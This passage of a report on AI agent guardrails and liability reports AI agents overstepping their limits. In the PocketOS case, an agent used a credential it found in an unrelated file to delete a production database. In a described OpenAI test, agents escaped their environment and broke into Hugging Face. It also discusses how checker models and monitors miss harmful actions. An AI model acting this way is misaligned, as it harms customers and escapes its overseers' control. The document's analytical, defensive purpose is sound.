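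Like Lakera's service, the Decisions API does not stop anything by itself. The developer has to write the question, choose the thresholds and make sure no command can run without the check.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains how a developer using the Agents SDK, the company's kit for building agents, can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, the run pauses and returns a list of pending actions. The developer's application approves or rejects each one, then resumes the run from the same point. The application can save the paused run, so a manager could approve a refund the next morning, whereas an approval request in Microsoft's toolkit normally times out after 300 seconds.

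Developers using the kit must decide who approves the use of a tool. OpenAI's sample code for cancelling an order prints the name of the tool that needs approval and then approves it automatically. That keeps the sample short, but a developer who copied it would have an approval step that approves every request.

The kit's automatic checks also have gaps. Input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the retailer's first agent hands a refund to a second one, neither check examines the refund request. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put a check on the tool. Developers can also run an input check alongside the agent to save time, but the agent may then act before the check finishes.

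Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a built-in feature called Auto-review. Applications built with the Agents SDK or the Responses API, OpenAI's general interface to its models, do not include it. Their developers have to add review and enforcement to their own harness, though OpenAI publishes the Codex reviewer's policy as an example they can follow.

OpenAI added automatic review to another product, the Agents API, on 30 October. OpenAI runs the harness for that API, and a model can approve or deny requests based on the conversation and the risk.

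| OpenAI product | Check that OpenAI supplies | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents API | A model reviews supported requests, in eligible projects | Turn it on and pay for the extra tokens |
| Agents SDK | Software for running checks and pausing for approval | Write the checks and attach them to the right tools |
| Responses API | With GPT-6 Astra, monitoring of supported requests | Build any check that has to finish before an action |
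| Decisions API | A probability, choice or score | Write the question and enforce the answer |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model when it came out in September, has monitoring that can raise an alert or stop a conversation. But the monitoring runs while the agent keeps working, so the agent could issue a refund before the monitoring catches it.

OpenAI's most detailed advice is for agents that do authorised security testing. OpenAI tells developers to compare each action's target, arguments, identity and timing with a written scope. A separate reviewer should see the exact action and only the context it needs. Developers should also independently limit the agent's access to files and networks, and deny any action whose review times out. This advice would also suit the retailer's maintenance agent. Most of it concerns software around the reviewer, which the retailer would have to write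 or buy.

### Whether a lab should check its own agents

A company could now buy its agent, the model behind it and the check on the agent's actions all from OpenAI. This has advantages. OpenAI knows how it trained its models and can study their failures across many customers, so it may recognize an odd pattern that a retailer has never seen. When it improves a check, every customer who uses that check can get the new version. And a small company that would never shop for a guardrail might turn one on in a product it already has.

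The Decisions API's price is also hard for competitors to match. A million actions a month would cost about $1,000 at Ultra Security's rate of $1 per 1,000, compared with $200 for the Decisions API in the earlier example. That gap is large enough for buyers to notice, although Ultra Security's customers get more than a score.

The most serious objection is that a model and its checker may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg studied the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors tended to be more similar between models from the same provider. If GPT-6 Luna misunderstands a command in the same way as the agent that wrote it, the check adds little protection.

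But Kim and colleagues also found that larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Using Google's model to check OpenAI's agent may therefore help less than a buyer expects. A written rule or a sandbox fails for different reasons than a language model does, so it probably adds more protection than a second lab's model would.

A checker could also be lenient towards models like itself. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models comparing summaries of news articles tended to prefer their own, even where human readers judged the summaries equally good. The preference grew stronger when the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing better.

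This evidence justifies concern, but it doesn't show how often a gate would make errors. The models in that study are now old, and judging a summary is different from judging a command. Neither study tested decision models on agents' actions. A lab could settle much of the question by publishing how often its checker approves harmful commands from its own agents and from a rival's.

Commercial interest might bias a check even if the model had no such preference. A strict check interrupts customers and makes the lab's agents look less capable, so the lab has a reason to make it lenient. The check's alarms might also become evidence in court, and California is already suing OpenAI over harm by its agents. But a lab loses customers if its agents cause too many accidents, so it has a strong reason to prevent failures that customers can trace to it, and a weaker reason to prevent those that look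 like the customer's mistake.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in March 2026, raises the same concern about testing. Developers use Promptfoo's software to test how models from many labs respond to attacks. OpenAI planned to build it into Frontier, its platform for companies' agents, and said the open-source version would continue. Because that code is public, outsiders can inspect it and could develop their own version if OpenAI neglected it. But OpenAI now decides which attacks its own staff add next, including those that would expose weaknesses in its own models.

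Dependence on one supplier is a more ordinary risk. An outage at OpenAI could stop both the agent and its check. That is safe if the harness refuses unchecked commands, but it leaves the website without maintenance. OpenAI also retires products quickly. In June it announced the end of its Evals platform, which developers used for testing, and in August it shut down its Assistants API, an earlier interface for building agents. A retailer that uses the lab's check should keep its questions, labelled examples and thresholds where it can reuse them with a new model, though it would have to retune the thresholds.

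### What is left for independent vendors to sell

The labs have made it difficult to build a business on scoring alone. TypeSafe had a new kind of product, and within about two months OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all had versions of it. TypeSafe's main visible advantage over OpenAI is a lower price, which OpenAI could match at any time. A start-up that sells only a model's scores for how safe actions look will probably need to prove that its scores are much more accurate than the labs'.

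Vendors that enforce the result of a check are in a better position. A proxy or sandbox can apply one policy to agents from several labs, and it can block a command without interpreting it. Such a vendor can also use the labs' models as cheap components. For example, it could check written rules first, send only the unclear cases to the Decisions API, and switch to Jev or Gemini if OpenAI raised the price. The labs would be both its suppliers and its competitors, as cloud providers already are for many software companies.

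Independent vendors could also sell the work that a low price per token doesn't cover. Someone has to collect and label examples of the retailer's own commands, choose the thresholds, and repeat the test whenever the agent's model changes. This is closer to consulting than to software, so it is expensive to provide and hard to scale. Large banks may pay for it, but most small retailers will probably keep the lab's default settings.

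Outside testing is the service a lab is least able to provide for itself. A tester that doesn't sell models can compare the labs' checks on the same commands and publish what each one missed. Husain and Saha did this for six models with only 100 logs, so a useful test doesn't have to be expensive. It is less clear who would pay for regular tests, because labs have little reason to fund tests they might do badly on, and each customer would rather read the results for free.

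## The PocketOS deletion and the parties who could have prevented it

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live customer database, and apparently the backups, of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. In the example of the retailer's maintenance agent, a gate refuses a command to delete the database backups, but nothing stopped the PocketOS agent from running a similar one. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A cloud host called Railway stored the database. Nobody attacked PocketOS, so the case shows fairly clearly who could have prevented an ordinary mistake by an agent.

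### Nine seconds and a weekend

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X. The agent was working in the staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database on Railway. To do that it needed a token, a key that lets software act on an account, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

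The agent then used `curl`, a common program for web requests, to send Railway's API a one-line `volumeDelete` command. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

It is still unclear why a task in staging could reach live data. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the accident to 24 April and reports that the volume was tied to the live database. Some programmers concluded that PocketOS used one volume for both environments, but neither Crane's post nor Railway's reply settles whether it did.

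The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Railway could, in fact, recover the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not customers set up their own, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and the data was apparently restored in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).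 TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore it within an hour of stepping in. PocketOS therefore lost a weekend rather than three months of records. It may have spent much of that weekend waiting for someone at Railway who knew what the company could recover.

Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had violated every principle it was given. The reply, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence because a model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation from the conversation, whether or not it is the real cause. The safety rule quoted in the reply forbids destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, so as quoted it didn't cover the agent's request to a hosting company.

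### Anthropic

Anthropic controlled how readily the model acts outside its task. It could train a model to stop and ask when its credentials fail, and never to use a key it happens to find. This would benefit users of every tool that runs the model. But training only makes a mistake less likely, and Anthropic could not know what this token could do or what the volume held.

Crane expected AI vendors to reply that he should have used a better model, so he stressed that PocketOS was running Anthropic's most expensive one. He used most of his post to argue that Cursor and Railway were at fault, and left the model's share of the blame for later.

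Anthropic has more control in Claude Code, where a manual mode asks the user before running most shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system). In recent versions, Anthropic has made auto mode, in which a second model acts as reviewer, the usual starting point. PocketOS was using Cursor, so it had neither mode. Anthropic's checks don't prevent every such accident, either. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

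### Cursor

Cursor supplied the harness, so the `curl` command had to pass through its software before it ran. Crane says Cursor advertised guardrails in its documentation that can stop commands from destroying production environments (the live systems customers use), and emphasized human approval for sensitive operations in its advice to users. He also says Cursor marketed Plan Mode, in which the agent drafts a plan before writing code, as read-only until the user approves.

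How badly Cursor failed depends on its settings that day, which Crane's original post doesn't give. Cursor worked as configured if PocketOS had let it run every command without asking, but failed if PocketOS had required approval. Crane wrote in a later post, quoted by a reader on the programmers' forum Hacker News, that the agent was in Plan Mode and not working autonomously. If so, Cursor is hard to excuse, especially since Crane says that in December 2025 one of its employees acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode's limits. However, Cursor's *Plan Mode* page, as it stood in August 2026, describes research, questions and a written plan, but doesn't promise to block commands. An outside log of the run, which some guardrail vendors sell, could have settled the matter.

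With little effort, Cursor could have held any command that used a credential to change something on an outside service. It has since added a similar check. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* explains that commands on the user's approved list run at once and others run in a sandbox where possible. A second model reviews the rest and can allow a command, tell the agent to try something else or ask the user. A command that needs full network access can't use the sandbox, so today the `curl` request would go to the second model unless the user had already approved `curl`.

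The reviewer would have a good chance of catching it, because the word `volumeDelete` is in plain view. But on its forum, Cursor calls the mode "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and tells users who want strict control to approve commands themselves.

Cursor presented the new mode as a way to work longer with fewer interruptions, not as a response to PocketOS. Cursor had made the mode its default by 23 June, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks documentation changes. When Railway restored the data, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about the accident.

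### Railway

Railway decided what the token could do and how a deletion worked. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab had described the software behind the dashboard's delay in an earlier post. Cooper first reacted on X by saying that the accident "1000% shouldn't be possible", yet Railway warned in its documentation that the API call permanently deletes the volume and its data.

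Railway had also seen the problem before. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reported losing a database on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS accident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The warning was accurate, but software can send a deletion request without anyone reading the documentation.

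The fix took Railway about a week at most. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that, because of the PocketOS accident, API deletions now wait 48 hours as well. The company also delays deleting the backups. The delay appears to cost little, since the software for it already existed and Railway only has to store unwanted data for two more days. The delay does confuse some people. In August, meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working, and had repeated them because the volumes stayed on the list during the delay. Railway had emailed a link for restoring the data. Such an email would also alert a customer whose agent had deleted something without permission.

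Crane wanted Railway to go further and require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. Programmers on Hacker News objected that an agent would answer "yes" to a confirmation built into the API. An agent couldn't answer the text message, but waiting for a person to reply would hold up the automated scripts that many companies use to clear away old test systems. A delay lets those scripts run and still leaves two days to notice and undo a mistake; Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes.

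Crane says every Railway token has full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that Railway's setup steps made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Both could be right, because those limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains for its live service, so a token limited to the live environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the live database. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, but Abdelwahab doesn't list one among the ordinary types.

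Crane's complaint about backups is stronger. In February, Railway's *Backups* listed daily, weekly and monthly copies, kept for between six and 89 days. But he quotes another line from Railway's documentation warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Those copies help after a bad edit but not after the volume is wiped. Railway now also offers a recovery archive in a separate storage area, going back about four weeks, but customers have to turn it on.

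### PocketOS

PocketOS chose where to keep the token, what the agent could reach and how to back up its data. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported in the French press that much of the online reaction blamed Crane. Critics on Hacker News pointed out that he had left a powerful token on a machine where an agent was running commands, and had no recent copy of his data outside Railway. Several cited the old backup rule of keeping three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy in another place.

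Crane replied in the thread that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules, believed its keys were protected, and trusted the backups of a widely used host. One reader defended him, arguing that customers have to trust their vendors at some point. That defence is reasonable for the token, since Railway concedes that its design steered people to the wrong choice. It also partly holds for Cursor, if the company advertised the guardrails Crane describes.

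It is much weaker on backups. A nightly copy with another provider would have limited the loss to a day's bookings, whatever caused it, and should cost little for a small company's database. The newest usable copy was three months old, which suggests that nobody at PocketOS had recently tried to restore one. All five changes Crane calls for are ones vendors would make, although he also advises other Railway customers to check their own tokens and backups.

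Crane wrote that he had contacted a lawyer. Contracts for cloud software typically provide the service "as is", exclude liability for lost data and cap what the vendor owes at about a year's fees. Under such terms, PocketOS could recover little from a vendor, even one it proved was at fault, unless the law overrode the contract. For a small customer, a year's fees may be less than what that Saturday cost. Documentation can also shift risk to the customer. Cursor, for example, describes its "Run Everything" mode as a choice for users who accept the risk.

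The rental firms were in a worse position than PocketOS. They presumably had no contract with Anthropic, Cursor or Railway, and the only one of these precautions they could have taken was to keep their own copy of the bookings.

### Which guardrails would have stopped the call

PocketOS could also have used the kinds of outside control described earlier. The table applies them to the facts of the accident.

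| Control | Set-up | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection detector | Any | No, because there was no attack to detect |
| Gateway for MCP tools | Any | No, because the agent used the shell |
| Written rules on shell commands | Permit only listed programs, not including `curl` | Yes, unless the agent sent the request another way |
| Web proxy | No direct connections; block Railway's address, or decrypt requests and block `volumeDelete` | Yes |
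| Sandbox | No internet access, or no access to the file holding the token | Yes |
| Model that scores commands | Check every command before it runs and hold risky ones | Probably |
| Monitoring that only sends alerts | Any | No, because nine seconds is too short for a person to react |

Two of these controls are harder to set up than they look. A coding agent usually has to run the code it writes, and that code can send the same web request as `curl`. A list of permitted programs is therefore reliable only if the agent's code can't reach the internet. Railway's API receives harmless and destructive commands at the same web address, and they differ only in the text of the request. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't read that text, so it has to block all of the commands or none. PocketOS could have blocked all requests to Railway for a task in staging, but it would have needed an exception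 whenever the agent had to use Railway.

Each successful control in the table would also have worked only if PocketOS had set it up correctly. A company that left a powerful token in a forgotten file would probably not have written a rule against `volumeDelete`, while one that had already moved its keys out of the agent's reach would have been in little danger from this call. Commercial guardrails are therefore most likely to protect customers who are already careful, unless the vendor ships them with strict defaults.

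### The least-cost avoider

Economists and lawyers call the party that could prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider, and often argue that this party should bear the loss. In the PocketOS case, a different company was the least-cost avoider for each precaution.

| Precaution | Party best placed to take it | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delay deletions by 48 hours | Railway | Deletions inside the database, and any that nobody notices in time |
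| Offer tokens limited to one kind of action | Railway | Customers who choose a broader token anyway |
| Hold risky commands for approval | Cursor | Commands that the reviewer misjudges or a tired user approves |
| Keep a recent backup elsewhere | PocketOS | The newest data, and the hours offline |
| Train the model to stop and ask | Anthropic | The cases in which it still doesn't |

Railway has the weakest excuse for not preventing this deletion. It had already built the delay, needed to change only one part of its system, and could have protected every customer from careless people as well as agents. But an outside backup would have covered more kinds of loss. If the harm is losing customer data for any reason, PocketOS was probably the least-cost avoider, because only PocketOS knew how much a day's bookings were worth and which other copies existed.

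When several companies share responsibility for preventing a mistake, each also has less reason to act. Railway could assume that customers kept their own backups, while PocketOS assumed that Railway's would survive. Cursor could expect users to review dangerous commands before approving them, and Crane expected Cursor to block such commands. Any one of these precautions could have prevented most of the loss, so each company could rely on the others to catch the mistake and blame them if they didn't.

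When one company fills several of these roles, it has fewer others to blame. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which supplies both a coding agent and the databases behind its customers' applications, deleted a customer's production database. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better recovery and a planning-only mode, according to Fortune (2025). Cursor has since moved closer to combining roles too. SpaceX, which also trains AI models, agreed in June 2026 to buy it for $60 billion, and the two were already training a model together, according to Fortune (2026).

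A new precaution can also encourage customers to neglect their own. In May, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). A command had erased the contents of the customer's database, and Railway's dashboard showed no backups. According to the accepted answer, Railway's safeguards cover deleting a volume but not commands run inside a database. It isn't clear whether the customer had skipped backups because of the PocketOS rescue, but the customer told Railway that its post about the PocketOS accident had arguably implied more protection than exists.

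## Liability under California and European Union law

Contract terms may leave PocketOS with little to claim from its vendors, but the drivers who came to collect their cars never signed those contracts. People harmed by an agent can rely on general law instead, which California and the European Union have both recently changed. California has removed one defense that companies might raise in court. From 9 December 2026, the European Union makes software companies liable for some kinds of harm even if they were careful.

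### One defence fewer in California

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), codified at Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

AB 316 doesn't create a new duty. California already held people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to an analysis for the state Legislature. A plaintiff who relies on that rule still has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also still show that someone else was at fault, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation.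 The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed even this limited bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

Suppose the retailer's customer-service agent gives a customer's address to a stranger, who then burgles the house. If the customer sues, the retailer can't defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision by itself. But it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the disclosure, or that the lab or the guardrail vendor was to blame. The foreseeability argument might partly revive the old excuse, since a company could say that no one predicted its model's behavior. That claim will become harder to believe as the news covers more agents' mistakes.

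AB 316 clearly covers a lab that developed the AI and a deployer that used it. Whether it covers guardrail vendors is less clear. It defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which describes a trained detector but probably not an engine that applies written rules. In a case like PocketOS's, Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS would all lose the autonomy defence. Railway wouldn't need it, because it only received a request from someone else's agent. All four could still blame one another, so AB 316 makes it more likely that somebody pays, but it doesn't determine who.

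### The state's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when their agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

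California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. It makes these allegations about OpenAI's safeguards:

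- OpenAI builds protections into its public models but leaves them out, or removes them, when it trains and tests experimental ones.
- The test environment had flaws that agents could exploit.
- For weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

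The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

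OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company had already acknowledged the escape in August and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that month that OpenAI also wanted California to strengthen its law by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity.

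Other labs' failures could help OpenAI show that nobody yet knew how to contain such models, but they are a poor excuse if all the labs were careless. The later improvements suggest that better containment was possible, but they don't prove that OpenAI was careless in July. The state may find its deception claim the easiest to prove, since a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its own records. The nuisance claim is a less familiar use of nuisance law for software, and a court would have to accept that a company's testing threatens the public at large.

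The state wants restitution, the surrender of profits, court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, they would owe $5 billion.

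Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits brought a broader case under the same unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The plaintiffs seek an injunction, so a win would change the labs' practices without compensating the organisations the agents broke into.

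Both suits are mainly about what labs' models did during testing and internal use, where one company trains the model, runs the agent and supplies the controls, so it is fairly clear whom to sue. A retailer's agent involves at least three companies, so a ruling against OpenAI would help a customer who was burgled only a little. The ruling could still matter to guardrail vendors, because if the court describes adequate isolation and monitoring for a lab, later plaintiffs can cite that standard.

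### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration would rather have courts police AI than write new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks as supporters of this approach. On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but didn't specify the consequences of failing to do so.

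Under a liability approach, a company that expects to pay for accidents can choose its own controls and change them as models improve, whereas a regulator would have to guess now which controls agents need. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that liability gives companies a reason to test before release, not only after someone is hurt. But the approach works only if courts would make companies pay, and lawyers doubt they would.

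One obstacle to liability is that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In the same article, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns of acts that would be crimes if a person did them but for which nobody would be liable. Rossini (2026), writing on 2 December in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also found that essential gaps remain, especially for the companies that develop models.

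Plaintiffs can prove negligence without proving intent, but there are few precedents on how careful an AI company has to be. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, if the courts see the technology as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for all of these are still forming. Anat Lior of Drexel University is more optimistic that plaintiffs can prove fault. She argues that a court can infer it from the event itself, without learning how the software works, as it could if a driverless car ran a red light.

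The administration's position is also less favorable to plaintiffs than it sounds. In March, it recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). A lab might invoke such a rule whenever a fraudster hijacks a retailer's agent by prompt injection, even though the retailer itself used the agent lawfully.

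Members of Congress have proposed different liability rules, two of which Stanciuc describes. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer pay if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack, while a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make even a careful developer pay. A third proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would require a developer whose system causes harm to prove that it adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* notes that deployers would be liable under the act only if they misused the system on purpose or substantially modified it in ways the developer hadn't authorised or anticipated.

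Existing product-liability law often involves a similar question about alternative designs. Developers may argue that this question doesn't suit language models because, as the National Law Review describes the argument, nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. Guardrails weaken this argument because a plaintiff who can't say which of a model's internal numbers should have been different can still say that the harness should have required a person's approval before deleting a database. A judge can understand that alternative, and the harness's maker can usually estimate its cost.

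### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union is stricter, at least for consumers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

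The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly defines software as a product. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the law, extend this definition to software that customers use through the cloud and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The definition therefore covers a hosted detector such as Lakera Guard as well as a program that a retailer installs.

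The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 law still governs older ones. Because an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, few agents are likely to stay under the old law for long. Each member state must also pass its own version, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many were behind. Germany's parliament gave its bill a first reading in March, and the law is planned to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026).

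If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. A log of the agent's actions kept by an outside vendor could help either side, and a court would probably ask the vendor for it.

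Several companies can be liable for the same damage, and the claimant can demand the whole amount from any of them. If a defective agent and a defective guardrail together cause €3,000 of damage in someone's home, the owner can collect all of it from the agent's maker, which can then try to recover a share from the guardrail vendor. A company can't reduce what it owes the owner by blaming an attacker, such as an untraceable fraudster who used prompt injection, though the owner's own carelessness might reduce the claim.

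### Whether a guardrail is a component

The directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected with it, so a guardrail easily qualifies. It is harder to say whether the agent's maker is liable for the guardrail, because that depends on whether the connection was within the maker's control.

| Situation | Who made the connection | Who could be liable if the guardrail is defective |
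|---|---|---|
| A coding tool ships with its own reviewing model | The tool vendor | The tool vendor |
| A tool vendor builds another company's detector into its agent | The tool vendor | The tool vendor and the detector's maker |
| A retailer adds a proxy to an agent it bought | The retailer | The proxy's maker, if the proxy is a product in its own right |
| A retailer builds an agent and adds a commercial detector | The retailer, as maker of the agent | The retailer and the detector's maker |

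In the third row, the agent's maker would not be liable for the proxy even if its software had hooks for guardrails or its website recommended that brand, because under the recitals neither amounts to consent. A maker therefore takes on less legal risk for a guardrail it recommends than for one it builds in. This is unfortunate, since small customers are more likely to use a control that is on by default. However, the maker remains liable for defects in the agent itself, and a court might decide that an agent without a basic check was defective from the start.

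The last row reflects the directive's rule that a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A retailer that assembles an agent from a lab's model and a free framework could therefore be liable for it even if the retailer was not at fault, as if it had sold the agent.

When a court decides whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, was defective, it must consider any failure to prevent that damage. This surely applies to guardrails too. One missed attack wouldn't automatically make a detector defective, because nobody is entitled to expect perfection from a product whose vendor openly reports its errors. But the court also considers how the vendor presents the product. If a vendor advertises control of every action and its proxy never checked the action that did the harm, the claimant can cite the advertising. A warning deep in the documentation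 might not protect the vendor, since warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

A guardrail vendor has some defences of its own. A component's maker isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or the instructions of that product's manufacturer. That should protect a vendor whose policy engine correctly applied a retailer's bad rule. A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, although member states may remove this defence. It would be weak in a case about an ordinary prompt injection, because vendors describe such attacks in their own advertising.

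### Free software

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository isn't commercial by itself, and the recitals presume that non-profit organisations are not acting commercially when they supply such software. The directive therefore probably doesn't cover the version of agentgateway that the Agentic AI Foundation hosts. If a manufacturer builds that version into a commercial agent, the manufacturer is liable for defects in it.

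Microsoft's toolkit is a closer case. It is free and open source, but Microsoft recommends its own paid cloud as the fastest way to deploy it. Being free doesn't by itself exempt the toolkit, because the directive covers products that companies supply free in the course of business. Under the recitals, software is commercial if it is supplied for a price, or for personal data that the supplier uses for purposes other than improving the software. The recitals don't mention software that a company gives away to attract cloud customers. Pipelock raises a similar question, since it has a free core and paid plans. A court could reasonably decide either way, and the decision will affect how willing large companies are to give guardrails away.

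### Why most business losses fall outside

These rules benefit only natural persons, not companies. The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for those purposes.

| What an agent does | Covered by the directive? |
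|---|---|
| Deletes a person's family photos, with no other copy | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Deletes photos that the owner can restore free from a backup | Probably not, because there may be no material loss |
| Turns off a home's heating, so that the pipes burst | Yes |
| Destroys a freelancer's laptop, used for work and games | Yes for the laptop, no for files used in the work |
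| Deletes a car-rental firm's bookings | No |
| Pays a fraudster $5,000 of a retailer's money | No |
| Shows a customer's address to a stranger | Not by itself, though data-protection law may apply |

*The table assumes that a defect in the agent or its guardrail caused the loss.*

The losses that customers buy guardrails to prevent are mostly in the lower half of the table. The fraudulent refund is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss without injury or property damage, and the recitals exclude such losses even when the victim is a person. A business can still sue under its contract or under national laws on fault, which the directive does not affect. The directive will therefore put much more pressure on the makers of home assistants and personal agents than on the companies that sell guardrails to retailers and banks.

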